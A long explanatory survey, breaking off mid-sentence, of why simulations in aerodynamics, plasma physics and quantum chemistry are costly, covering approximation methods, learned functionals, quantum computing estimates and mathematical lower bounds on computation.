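The predicted date for large-eddy simulation was too pessimistic, at least for wind-tunnel conditions. In 2021, *Large eddy simulation of aircraft at affordable cost* reported wall-modelled simulations of a realistic aircraft that took about a day on graphics processors. They needed fewer grid points than even recent estimates.

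Averaged simulation is still the standard tool for designing an aircraft's shape for cruise, when the air mostly follows the surface. *HiLiftAeroML* (Ashton, Clark and colleagues, 2026) lists public collections of averaged simulations of full aircraft, with grids of about 6 to 43 million cells. The paper's own collection, from engineers at NVIDIA, Boeing and Cadence, has 1,800 wall-modelled simulations of an airliner with flaps and slats extended for take-off or landing. Each used 300 to 500 million cells, at least 20 million times fewer than Spalart's count for direct simulation.

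However, the 1,800 simulations used a Reynolds number of 1.6 million, which is typical of a wind tunnel. *Performance of wall-modeled LES with boundary-layer-conforming grids for external aerodynamics* (2021) gives about 50 million as typical of flight. Raising the Reynolds number that far would take about 50 times as much computation per simulation, if computation grows as the Reynolds number to the power 1.14. For direct simulation, the same increase would take about 22,000 times as much.

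All the methods that are practical to run work poorly near stall. As a wing tilts upwards, its lift increases until the air separates from the upper surface and the lift falls. Engineers need to know the maximum lift because it limits how slowly an aircraft can land. NASA aims to predict maximum lift to within 5%.

*High-Lift Prediction Workshops* (Rumsey, 2024) reviews a series of exercises in which many teams simulated the same aircraft. At the 2017 workshop, averaged simulations that got the lift about right near its maximum usually did so because their errors partly cancelled. They predicted too much separation on the outer wing and too little near the root. The spread between different codes also did not shrink from medium to fine grids. In a later test, *Numerical Simulation of Three-dimensional High-Lift Configurations Using Data-Driven Turbulence Model* (2025) found that one averaged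 model put the maximum lift 6.35% too low. A correction fitted to data (covered in a later section) halved the error.

Wall-modelled simulation does better near stall, but not reliably. Ashton and colleagues' simulations of a landing configuration matched wind-tunnel measurements of lift and drag well, although the experiment covered only three of the angles they simulated. *General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part I* (2025) tested two wall models on the same family of aircraft, and both deviated significantly from the reference data near and beyond stall. The paper suggests that errors in the wall treatment dominate there.

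More grid points might help, but engineers do not know how many are enough. The 2021 study of boundary-layer grids estimates that a wall-modelled simulation at a Reynolds number of 5 million needs between about 10 million and about a billion points, depending on the accuracy required.

Participants in a NASA workshop agreed that wall-modelled simulation had made substantial progress in predicting maximum lift, but did not consider it ready as a general design tool (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025, *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications*). Its predictions of flow separation on the flaps and of the point where smooth flow turns turbulent were still poor, and at low angles of attack it often did worse than averaged simulation. No one had shown that it could predict the maximum lift of a realistic aircraft that researchers had not already used to check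 their codes.

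## Electrons, particles and designs: problems with many dimensions

A grid around an airliner has three dimensions, however fine it is. In some other problems the unknown function depends on more variables: six for a plasma, often dozens for an engineering design, and thousands for the electrons in a large molecule.

### Plasmas and thin gases

A simulation of ordinary air can store just one average velocity at each point, because frequent collisions keep the spread of molecular speeds close to a standard one set by the temperature. In a hot plasma, or in the thin air around a returning spacecraft, collisions are too rare to do this. Fast and slow particles at the same place can then behave differently, so the simulation has to solve kinetic equations, which track the number of particles at each combination of position and velocity, in six dimensions plus time.

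With 100 points per axis, a grid over position alone has 10^6 values, but a grid over position and velocity has 10^12. At eight bytes per value, the memory needed rises from 8 megabytes to 8 terabytes. A supercomputer can hold 8 terabytes, but halving the spacing along all six axes multiplies the memory by 64 and, with time steps half as long, the computation by 128.

Fusion researchers can remove one of the six dimensions. The strong magnetic field in a fusion reactor makes each charged particle circle around a field line while moving along it. In a field of 5 tesla, a deuterium nucleus circles about 38 million times per second, so it completes hundreds of turns before the turbulence around it changes much. Its position on the circle therefore hardly matters, and fusion codes average over it. The five remaining dimensions are three position coordinates, the speed along the field line and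 a measure of how fast the particle circles. A grid with 100 points on each of these axes has 10^10 values, 100 times fewer than the six-dimensional grid, and the time steps no longer have to be short enough to follow the circling. This method, called gyrokinetics, can't describe anything that happens as fast as the circling, such as heating the plasma with radio waves tuned to that frequency.

### Searching for a design

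An engineer who varies 20 features of a wing, with 10 possible values for each, has 10^20 designs to choose from. Testing each design takes one simulation, so a million computers each running one simulation per second would need about three million years to test them all.

Engineers can avoid most of this work because they need only one good design. If the wing's performance changes smoothly with its shape, they can start from a reasonable design and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that improves performance. Finding that direction by changing one feature at a time takes 21 simulations, while adjoint methods, which a later section covers, need the equivalent of about two. Fitting a quadratic formula to the performance, with interactions between every pair of features, takes at least 231 simulations because the formula has 231 coefficients.

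These methods describe only the designs near the starting point, so they can miss a better wing with a very different shape. They also don't work for choices that can't be varied gradually, such as the number of engines.

### Why electrons need so many variables

The energy of the electrons in a molecule or a solid determines whether its atoms hold together and how it reacts. Computing that energy exactly is much harder than simulating the same number of planets. A simulation of N planets stores a position and a velocity for each, or 6N numbers. Electrons have no definite positions, so quantum mechanics describes them with a wavefunction, ψ, whose squared magnitude gives the probability of finding them in a particular arrangement. An arrangement of N electrons has 3N coordinates, so ψ is a function of 3N variables.

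The Schrödinger equation determines the wavefunction and the energy E:

Hψ = Eψ

Here H adds up the electrons' energy of motion, their attraction to the nuclei and the repulsion between every pair of electrons. Without the repulsion, the equation would split into a separate three-variable problem for each electron. The repulsion makes the chance of finding one electron at a given point depend on where all the others are, so a table of ψ has to cover every combination of positions.

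A computational physicist writing about the limits of AI worked out the size of this table for salt. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom together have 28 electrons, so the wavefunction has 84 variables, three for each electron. Even a crude grid with ten points per axis needs 10^84 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the electrons did not repel one another, 28 tables of 1,000 numbers would be enough.

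Electrons are identical, and swapping two with the same spin (a property with two possible values) only changes the sign of ψ, so only about 10^62 of those 10^84 numbers need to be stored. The 20 inner electrons hardly take part in bonding, so a chemist would usually treat them as fixed. Before allowing for swaps, the other eight still need 10^24 numbers on the same grid, which would fill about 8 trillion one-terabyte drives. Adding a second pair of atoms would square the 10^24 to 10^48.

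### The ladder of approximations

Chemists and physicists therefore almost always solve an easier problem. The table lists the main options and how the computation required by their standard versions grows.

| Method | What it gives up | Cost grows as | Effect of doubling N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density functional theory, simple versions | An exact account of how electrons avoid one another | N^3 | 8 times |
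| GW | Part of the electrons' response to one another | N^4 | 16 times |
| Coupled cluster, CCSD(T) | Reliability when no single arrangement of electrons dominates | N^7 | 128 times |
| Exact solution | Nothing, within the chosen set of orbitals | Exponential | Roughly squares the cost |

Density functional theory (DFT) replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, which depends on only three coordinates. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that DFT would be exact if anyone knew the formula for one part of the energy, the exchange-correlation functional. Nobody does, so researchers have proposed hundreds of approximations. The simplest, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a uniform gas.

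A DFT calculation represents the density with about N orbitals, each a function of three variables stored as a list of numbers. Larger systems need longer lists, with lengths proportional to N. The calculation has to keep every pair of orbitals independent. There are about N² pairs, and each takes a number of operations proportional to N, so the total number of operations grows as N³. More accurate functionals, called hybrids, also use information about pairs of orbitals, which makes the total grow as N⁴ in standard versions.

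GW usually starts from a DFT calculation. It computes the energy needed to add or remove an electron, allowing for how the other electrons shift and partly screen its charge. It is named after the two quantities it multiplies: G, which describes how an electron moves through the material, and W, the screened repulsion between electrons.

Coupled cluster theory builds an approximate wavefunction by starting with the most important arrangement of electrons among the orbitals and adding corrections in which one, two or more electrons move to other orbitals. CCSD(T), the standard accurate version, includes single and double moves in full and estimates the effect of triple moves. Its slowest step sums over combinations of seven orbitals, so its computing time grows as N^7. Including moves of more electrons at once improves accuracy but makes computing time grow faster.

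### How long the calculations take

The same physicist estimated how long two of these methods would take on a 128-core computer, starting from one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons and assuming that the methods differ only in their exponents.

| Electrons | LDA, N^3 | GW, N^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

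The arithmetic is right, but recent GW calculations have needed much less computation than the table implies. *StochasticGW-GPU* (Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier run by Yu and Govoni with 10,368 electrons, which took just under ten hours on 10,368 graphics processors. Even if each graphics processor counts as 1,000 ordinary cores, that run used about 200 times less computation than the table implies.

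Other versions of GW reduce the exponent. Thomas and colleagues describe some whose cost grows roughly as N^3, and one whose cost grows as N^2.4. Their own code replaces sums over all orbitals with averages over random mixtures of them, so its cost grows only slightly faster than N. On about 1,000 graphics processors, it computed individual energy levels of a silicon cluster with 35,144 electrons in minutes. The random sampling added an error of less than 0.03 electronvolts (eV), the usual unit for the energies of electrons in solids.

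This is a large reduction in the cost of GW, but it does not make GW itself more accurate.

### How accurate the approximations are

Band gaps are a good test of these methods. A band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a semiconductor or an insulator cannot have. Its width determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. In silicon, the width is about 1.1 eV.

The physicist asked how long it would take to compute the band gap of any given material to within 1%, and concluded that no practical method could do it. The physicist relied on results that Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev published in 2006. LDA often gave half the measured gap or less. A quick version of GW was much more accurate but was still off by 20% or more for some materials. A fuller version, which repeats the calculation until its input and output agree, was off by 7% for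 calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*. They compared four versions of GW with two of the best density functionals, and 94 materials had results from every method.

| Method | Average error, ignoring sign | Average error, with sign |
|---|---|---|
| mBJ functional | 0.58 eV | −0.42 eV |
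| HSE06, a hybrid functional | 0.82 eV | −0.68 eV |
| One-pass GW, simplified screening | 0.46 eV | −0.13 eV |
| One-pass GW, full screening | 0.31 eV | +0.06 eV |
| Self-consistent GW | 0.60 eV | +0.56 eV |
| Self-consistent GW with improved screening | 0.30 eV | +0.13 eV |

The fuller method from 2006 corresponds to self-consistent GW, which makes gaps about 15% too large. It is no more accurate here than the mBJ functional, although it takes far more computation. *All-electron Quasiparticle Self-consistent GW for Molecules and Periodic Systems* (2026) also found that self-consistent GW overestimated gaps, by about as much as one-pass GW underestimated them.

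The best method in the table is still far from 1%, and some of its successes are partly luck. It gives diamond a gap of 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV. But Großmann and colleagues point out that the calculation ignores atomic vibration, which lowers the gap by about 0.4 eV, and that another error in the method happens to cancel most of the resulting error. The method also needed so much memory and time that they tried it only on materials with up to six atoms in the repeating unit, and it worked for 101 of 171.

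For some materials, the measurements aren't accurate enough to test a 1% prediction either. The reference value for barium oxide was 4.8 eV, while the best calculation gave 4.07 eV. Two older experiments had found about 4.1 and 4.04 eV, and the sample that gave 4.8 eV may have had a contaminated surface.

So the physicist was right about accuracy, at least for now, but the timings for GW were much too pessimistic.

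### Learned density functionals

Nobody knows the exact exchange-correlation functional, so one option is to learn it from examples. Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, trained a neural network called Skala on about 400,000 energy differences, most of them from compute-intensive calculations at the level of CCSD(T). At each point in a molecule, Skala starts from the same information as a simple functional. It then passes information between points around the same atom, so it can learn effects that depend on more than the density at one place.

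Chemists usually aim for errors below 1 kcal/mol, which they call chemical accuracy. At room temperature, an error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier changes its predicted rate about fivefold. On GMTKN55, a standard collection of tests for molecules made of common elements, Skala's weighted average error is 2.8 kcal/mol. The best hybrid functional in the comparison has an error of 3.2, and the simpler functionals range from 5.6 to 8.4.

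The compute Skala needs still grows as N^3, as it does for other simple functionals, but Skala reaches an accuracy that used to require a method growing as N^4. For a molecule with ten times as many electrons, this reduces the compute by a further factor of ten.

Skala is less reliable on problems unlike its training examples. Its error in predicting the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms is 0.92 kcal/mol when one arrangement of electrons dominates, and 1.23 kcal/mol when the test also includes molecules where none does. Its average error is 12.7 kcal/mol on a set of problems in which functionals tend to make an electron repel itself.

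Its training data also contained no solids. Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026), in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K*, tested the functional on solids, with mixed results. Its average error was about 0.3 kcal/mol for the energies that hold 13 forms of ice together. For the band gaps of 15 materials, its average error was 0.43 eV, similar to that of hybrids. But it consistently placed the atoms in crystals too close together.

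A more common use of machine learning in chemistry is to predict the forces between atoms without computing the electrons. A later section covers this use.

### Neural-network wavefunctions

A neural network can also represent the wavefunction itself. It takes the positions of all the electrons as input and outputs the value of ψ, which avoids storing a table with 3N axes. Training it doesn't require known answers, because a trial wavefunction can never have an average energy below the true lowest energy. The computer samples random arrangements of electrons, estimates the average energy and adjusts the network to lower it.

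Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation*, used this approach on molecules of up to 12 atoms, including benzene, which has 42 electrons. After extrapolating from networks of increasing size, they got total energies to within 1 kJ/mol, about a quarter of the 1 kcal/mol threshold for chemical accuracy. They also computed the energy barrier that cyclobutadiene, a small ring-shaped molecule, must cross to swap its long and short bonds. Earlier theoretical estimates ranged from 3 to 20 kcal/mol. The networks gave 9.2 kcal/mol, close to the best results from two other methods.

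With a network of fixed size, the running time grew as about N^2.1, but larger molecules need larger networks to stay within chemical accuracy. Allowing for this, the time grew as about N^5.2, compared with N^7 for CCSD(T) and exponential growth for an exact table. Jiang and colleagues measured this on small molecules, and it may not hold for large ones. Even if it does, ten times as many electrons would take about 160,000 times as much computation.

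Greater accuracy also requires larger networks. For benzene, the error fell as the number of network parameters to the power −0.52, so halving the error takes nearly four times as many parameters.

*A Survey of Neural Network Variational Monte Carlo* (2026) reports that current programs typically handle only tens of electrons. They have to evaluate the neural network for many sampled arrangements of the electrons and compute its second derivatives to find the electrons' kinetic energy, which takes a lot of memory.

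### Record exact calculations

In chemistry, an "exact" calculation is usually exact only for a chosen set of orbitals. It includes every way of placing the electrons in those orbitals, each called a determinant. Using fewer orbitals makes the calculation smaller but describes the molecule more crudely.

The first calculation with a billion determinants came in 1990. According to *Go Green* (2024), the record had reached 1.3 trillion by that year, in a calculation on propane. Propane has 26 electrons, but the calculation used a minimal set of orbitals, with only 46 places for electrons.

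Shayit, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction*, then computed a magnesium atom, whose 12 electrons could be put in 100 places in about 10^15 ways. The calculation took 8.6 hours on 1,500 nodes of a supercomputer, and its error was far below chemical accuracy. They reduced the memory for the main lists from 112 petabytes to 0.46 by skipping groups of determinants that did not contribute and storing the rest compactly.

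These improvements reduce the prefactor, but the growth is still exponential. Two magnesium atoms at the same level of detail would have 24 electrons in 200 places, or about 6 × 10^30 determinants, which is six quadrillion times as many. The largest single improvement in 35 years was a factor of 1,000.

### Quantum computers

Quantum computers could in principle avoid the exponential growth. An ordinary computer needs 2^n numbers to describe the state of n quantum bits, or qubits, while a quantum computer needs only the n qubits. To find the lowest energy, it also needs a starting state that resembles the lowest-energy state. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) explains that quantum algorithms are efficient when such a starting state is available, but that researchers don't expect either kind of computer to solve every case efficiently. (The next section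 covers the proofs.) For molecules with a good starting state, the computation needed on a quantum computer would grow as a power of the molecule's size instead of exponentially.

The usual target is the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms in the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The standard simplified model has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which gives more than 10^35 determinants. Many researchers thought ordinary computers could not solve this model.

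*Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated the model's energy on ordinary computers to within about 1.25 kcal/mol. The team found that the cluster has a great many competing states, but each is fairly simple. They ranked 78,750 candidates with fast methods, then applied more accurate methods to the best. The largest part of the work took about 2.8 million core-hours, which Frontier would complete in 46 seconds if it could run at its full theoretical speed.

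Their result relies on extrapolation, and no theory guarantees that the extrapolation is right. The calculated strict upper limit on the energy was still 8.8 kcal/mol above their estimate. Bringing that limit to within 1 kcal/mol would take about 4 billion core-hours, or 23 hours on Frontier at full speed. The best estimate for a future quantum computer is 8.6 hours.

A quantum computer would also have to be affordable. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) compared the costs of using quantum and ordinary computers for seven difficult molecular models, including this one. They estimated that a quantum computer would need 4 to 18 million physical qubits and take half an hour to nine days. At an optimistic $7,000 per hour for the quantum computer, ordinary computers would still be cheaper for six of the seven models. Either could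 be cheaper for the FeMo-cofactor, depending on the classical method and how they extrapolated its cost.

But the same study found a serious error in earlier work on ordinary computers. A published energy for a model of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, was about 20 kcal/mol too high. Experts had expected the method to be accurate for a model this small, with 25 electrons in 23 orbitals. But the method can pass its convergence tests even when it has settled on the wrong state.

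Today's quantum computers are much smaller than the ones in these estimates. In July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a quantum computation beyond the reach of leading classical methods, but it was not a chemistry problem. In May, IBM (2026), the Cleveland Clinic and the Japanese research institute RIKEN announced a 12,635-atom simulation of a protein, a molecule bound to it and the surrounding water. Ordinary computers divided the system into fragments, and quantum computers, using at most 94 qubits, worked on the harder ones. IBM acknowledges in *12,635原子を持つタンパク質複合体のシミュレーションを行う量子中心のスーパーコンピューティング* that the method does not yet outperform the best classical ones.

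The team's first simulation of this kind had 303 atoms, and the main obstacle to a larger one was preparing the fragments on the ordinary computers. Doubling the number of atoms multiplied the computation for this step by 32, so going from 303 atoms to 12,635 would have multiplied it by more than 100 million. The team avoided this by preparing each fragment using only its surroundings, since electrons more than about 10 ångströms (a billionth of a metre) away have almost no quantum effect on it. The computation per fragment therefore doesn't grow with the size of the protein, and the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms.

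## What mathematics proves about unavoidable cost

The team that simulated the 12,635-atom protein complex could limit the computation required because distant electrons hardly affect one another. Without a simplifying fact like this, an efficient method may not exist, and mathematicians can sometimes prove that none does. Such a proof, called a lower bound, shows that no algorithm of a stated kind can solve a stated class of problems with less than a given amount of computation.

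A lower bound covers algorithms that nobody has invented yet, including any that an advanced AI might find. But it holds only for a particular class of problems, kind of information about them, and measure of error. Changing any of these can remove the bound, so an engineer has to check whether their problem meets the conditions.

### A bump between the samples

Suppose an algorithm has to reconstruct an unknown function of d variables, each running from 0 to 1. It can ask for the function's value at any point it likes, and it knows in advance only that the first r derivatives stay within fixed limits. To guarantee an error of at most ε everywhere, it needs about

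n = ε^(−d/r)

samples, apart from a factor that depends on d and r but not on ε. The Soviet mathematician Nikolai Bakhvalov proved in 1959 that computing the function's average takes the same exponent.

For r = 2 and an error of 0.01, the formula gives 1,000 samples in 3 dimensions and 10^20 in 20 dimensions, the same as a grid with ten points per axis. Coveney and Succi give the error of a grid method of order p as proportional to n^(−p/d). When p = r, no algorithm can achieve a better exponent if only the function's smoothness is known.

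The proof uses functions with a bump or dip where the algorithm takes no samples. Suppose the limit on the second derivative allows a function to rise by at most 1 and fall back to zero across the full width of the domain. A bump one tenth as wide can then be at most one hundredth as high, or 0.01. The 20-dimensional domain contains 10^20 cells, each 0.1 wide, so an algorithm that takes fewer than 10^20 samples leaves at least one cell empty. Two functions can be zero everywhere except in that cell, where one has a bump of height 0.01 and the other a dip of the same depth. Every sample is zero for both, so the algorithm must give both the same answer. The functions differ by 0.02 at the centre of the cell, so that answer is wrong by at least 0.01 for one of them.

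Even a very intelligent algorithm can't choose the points better than a simple one, because each sample returns zero and gives no information about where to sample next.

The argument is weaker for averages in high dimensions, because a bump fills so little of its cell. If the bump's height averages half its maximum along each axis, it averages about a millionth of the maximum over a 20-dimensional cell. The exponent of 1/ε is still right, but the factor in front could be tiny. Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2013) showed in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* that the number of samples does grow exponentially with d for several classes of smooth functions, provided the limits on the derivatives are loose enough.

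### Infinitely smooth functions

Smoother functions need fewer samples. In 20 dimensions, raising r to 4 cuts the number of samples from 10^20 to 10^10, and raising it to 20 cuts the number to 100.

Erich Novak and Henryk Woźniakowski proved in 2009 that approximating a function of many variables can be intractable even when the function is infinitely smooth. Suppose the function and its derivatives of every order lie between −1 and 1. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) gives their result that guaranteeing any error below 1 in d dimensions takes at least 2^(d/2) samples, with d/2 rounded down. With fewer samples, no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error than answering zero everywhere. The minimum is 1,024 samples in 20 dimensions and about 10^15 in 100.

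This time the hidden function is built from sums of variables instead of a narrow bump. We can group 20 variables into ten pairs, add up each pair, and consider functions that change in a straight line as any one sum changes and the others stay fixed. Each such function has 2^10, or 1,024, coefficients. With only 1,023 samples, some choice of coefficients, not all zero, makes the function zero at every sample. We can then scale it so that its largest absolute value is 1. Each sum runs from 0 to 2, so a straight line that stays between −1 and 1 has a slope of at most 1, and the same reasoning limits all the other derivatives. The function is as smooth as the conditions require, but its samples are the same as those of a function that is zero everywhere.

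### Ways around the bound

Random sampling (Monte Carlo) avoids the exponential growth when only an average is needed. The typical error of an average over n random points is σ/√n, where σ measures how much the function varies. This formula does not include the number of dimensions. Coveney and Succi compare this error with the grid error and conclude that random sampling is more efficient once d exceeds 2p. The table shows the samples needed for an error of 0.01, with σ and the factors in front of the grid formulas set to 1.

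| Dimensions | Grid, second order | Grid, fourth order | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 32 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 10^20 | 10^10 | 10,000 |

When an algorithm samples at random points, a bump can't be reliably hidden between them, because the function is fixed before the points are drawn. But the error is then only probably small, and with plain random sampling each further decimal digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many samples. Bakhvalov also proved that the best possible random method for functions of d variables with r bounded derivatives has an error of about n^(−1/2 − r/d) after n samples. For r = 2 and d = 20 the exponent is −0.6, so even the best method would need about 2,000 samples where plain random sampling needs 10,000.

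The variation σ can also be enormous. Coveney and Succi point out that a simulation of 100 rigid molecules, with 12 numbers for each, samples a space of 1,200 dimensions and runs easily on a supercomputer. But even for 100 spherical molecules, a random move has one chance in 10^260 of landing on an arrangement that matters. Such simulations therefore depend on importance sampling, which draws the likely arrangements more often. This requires some knowledge of where those arrangements are.

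Another way to reduce the number of samples is to require a small error only on average over many functions, not for the worst one. Woźniakowski proved in 1991 that, for one family of rough random functions, the number of samples needed to compute a function's average grows as 1/ε times (log 1/ε)^((d−1)/2), which is far slower than ε^(−d/r). The writer Gwern Branwen's reply to complexity arguments, which a later section covers, relies partly on the difference between worst cases and useful ones. This is a strong point, but engineers rarely know which probability distribution their problems come from. A search for the best design may also lead to unusual cases, where a guarantee about average error is less useful.

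The largest savings come from structure. Suppose a function of 20 variables takes ten possible values for each:

- If only three of the variables matter, and someone knows which, 1,000 points are enough.
- If the function is a sum of 20 functions of one variable each, about 200 are enough.
- If swapping any two variables leaves the function unchanged, the number of different points falls from 10^20 to about 10 million.

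*Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* notes that the functions in real problems very often have extra structure, and studies functions that depend on only a few combinations of their variables. The Reynolds number is a familiar example of such a combination. It lets an engineer vary one number instead of varying a flow's speed, size and viscosity separately.

### Do neural networks escape?

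In 2018, Jiequn Han, Arnulf Jentzen and Weinan E used neural networks to solve three equations in 100 dimensions, one each from finance, control theory and physics. The errors were below 0.5%, and each solution took less than half an hour on a laptop. A grid with ten points per axis would have had 10^100 points.

Han, Jentzen and E's method relies on random sampling. In a block with no edges, the temperature at a point equals the average starting temperature of the places that random walkers reach from that point. Averaging over 10,000 walkers gives about the same accuracy in 100 dimensions as in three. In the equations they solved, the unknown solution also affects what each walker contributes, so a simple average is not enough. They trained neural networks to supply the missing part. They computed the solution at a single starting point, not over the whole 100-dimensional space.

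Theorems now explain part of this success. Mathematicians have proved that a network of moderate size can represent the solutions of several families of equations, including some from heat flow and option pricing. *Finite Expression Approximation of High-Dimensional PDEs Without the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liu and Yang, 2026) proves that ordinary formulas can do this too, using a fixed list of operations such as addition, multiplication, sines and powers of two. For heat equations with a nonlinear term, the paper's bound on the computation needed to evaluate the answer grows slightly faster than d^8/ε^4 in the most favourable case. Doubling the dimension therefore multiplies the bound by a little over 256, whereas it squares the number of points in a grid.

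For 100 dimensions and an error of 0.01, d^8/ε^4 is 10^24, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant. The laptop results show that real calculations can take far less computation. But Liu and Yang's bound leaves out the work of constructing formulas for the problem's data and, for some of the equations, of finding suitable random samples. It also assumes exact arithmetic.

The assumption of exact arithmetic matters a great deal because it lets each constant in a network hold unlimited digits. One theorem they use provides a network that can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, with a size proportional to d^4 regardless of the accuracy. This is compatible with the bump argument because the size doesn't include the digits in each constant. In 20 dimensions, each of the 10^20 cells could contain either a bump or a dip, so specifying one such function takes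 10^20 binary digits. A network with 20^4, or 160,000, constants would have to store an average of about 600 trillion digits in each. When the starting data have a simple formula, as they often do in finance, this problem doesn't arise and random walkers do save computation.

Even when a small network exists, training may not find it. For example, a network with 41 neurons can produce a spike that fits inside one of the 10^20 cells. It uses two neurons for each of the 20 axes to measure distance from the spike's centre, and one more to combine the results. An algorithm that uses only point samples can't detect the spike unless a sample falls in that cell. Philipp Grohs and Felix Voigtlaender proved in 2021 that such algorithms, including the usual ways of training networks, cannot in general reach the accuracy that the existence theorems allow.

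Training a network on a known equation provides more information than training it on samples of the answer, because its output can be tested against the equation, though only at particular points. In eight dimensions, a peak one tenth as wide as the domain along each axis fills a hundred-millionth of the volume, so a few thousand random points would almost certainly miss it. Singh and Silvester (2026), in *DAS-PINNs for high-dimensional partial differential equations*, therefore trained a second network to place new points where the first satisfied the equation worst. They tested the method on localised solutions in up to eight space dimensions. On a moving peak in only two dimensions, its overall relative error was still about 9%, and an ordinary grid could easily do better.

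Neural solvers often struggle to reach high accuracy in very high dimensions, even when the true solution is simple, according to *Finite Expression Method with TranNet-based Function Learning for High-Dimensional Partial Differential Equations* (Huynh, Bao and colleagues, 2026). Searching for an explicit formula can give much more accurate answers, sometimes to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. But there are about 10^18 ways to choose 20 operations from a list of eight, and the program has to fit the constants in each candidate formula it tries. Huynh and colleagues use reinforcement learning to concentrate on promising combinations, but this doesn't guarantee that they find the best one.

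Some networks learn an operator, which turns one function into another, such as a starting temperature profile into the profile an hour later. Samuel Lanthaler and Andrew Stuart proved in 2023 that if only the operator's smoothness is known, the number of network parameters needed to reach an error of ε can grow exponentially with a power of 1/ε. They also proved that a network designed around the structure of the Hamilton–Jacobi equations avoids this growth. So neural networks can avoid the curse of dimensionality, but only on problems whose structure they can represent and learn.

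### Hard problems with short descriptions

Bounds on the number of samples do not apply to finding a molecule's lowest energy, because a short list of its nuclei and electrons determines that energy completely. The difficulty is in computing it. Computer scientists study this kind of difficulty by sorting problems into classes.

NP contains the problems whose solutions an ordinary computer can check quickly. QMA is its quantum counterpart, in which a quantum computer does the checking and the proposed solution may be a quantum state. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that finding the lowest energy of interacting electrons in an arbitrary magnetic field is as hard as any problem in QMA. They also proved that a fast way to compute the exact universal functional of density functional theory would make it possible to solve every problem in QMA quickly. In 2021, Bryan O'Gorman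 and colleagues extended the hardness result to electrons in a fixed set of orbitals, which is the form of the problem that chemists use.

These results make a fast, exact method for all molecules very unlikely, even on a quantum computer. However, the proofs rely on artificial arrangements of electrons that encode difficult logic puzzles. A real system that encoded such a puzzle would probably never reach its lowest energy when cooled, so the lowest energy would not describe its behaviour. If a material settles quickly into its lowest state, a quantum computer could in principle simulate the cooling, though this might still be hard on an ordinary computer.

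The results also assume that the hardest problems in QMA have no fast algorithm, which nobody has proved. Such assumptions can fail, even when they are widely accepted. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the problem's size, and hundreds of papers used it to argue that other problems were hard. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it by finding a faster algorithm, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. That algorithm's running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP, the question of whether every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, remains open. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) put the chance that some NP problems have no fast algorithm at 96%.

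A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved, without any such assumption, a lower bound on the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix. The permanent is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Elimination computes a determinant in relatively few steps, but the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any power of n. Anthropic's bound is exp(c (log n)^(4/3)), where c is an unspecified constant. If c is 1, the bound for a 100 × 100 matrix is about 2,000 operations, far below the roughly 10^30 that the best known method takes.

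For some problems, the best known algorithm matches the proven lower bound. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the best exponent for multiplying two n × n matrices is exactly 2.25, compared with 3 for the method taught at school. Doubling the size of a simulation dominated by matrix multiplication could therefore take 4.8 times as much computation instead of 8, but no algorithm built from ordinary arithmetic can have a lower exponent. OpenAI also reduced the number of operations for the Fourier transform, another common step in simulations, from n log n to about n√(log n), with a matching lower bound. For a billion points, this cuts the operations by a factor of about 5 if the two methods' constants are equal. Root.cz notes that the practical value of both algorithms depends on how efficiently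 they run on real hardware.

### What quantum computers can and cannot speed up

A quantum computer could find a hidden bump with fewer samples, but not exponentially fewer. Grover's algorithm searches an unordered list of N items in about √N steps, and mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can do better. For the 10^20 wing designs in the previous section, it would need about 8 billion simulations, run one after another on the quantum computer. At one per second, that would take about 250 years.

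Some other problems allow a larger saving. For yes-or-no questions in which any input is possible, the largest saving is a fourth power, according to Microsoft (2020). If a quantum algorithm reads the input T times, an ordinary one needs to read it at most about T^4 times.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured a broader limit, covering quantum algorithms that need to work on only most inputs. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, presents the proof, which a system built on an unreleased Anthropic model found and the Lean proof checker verified. The argument has three steps:

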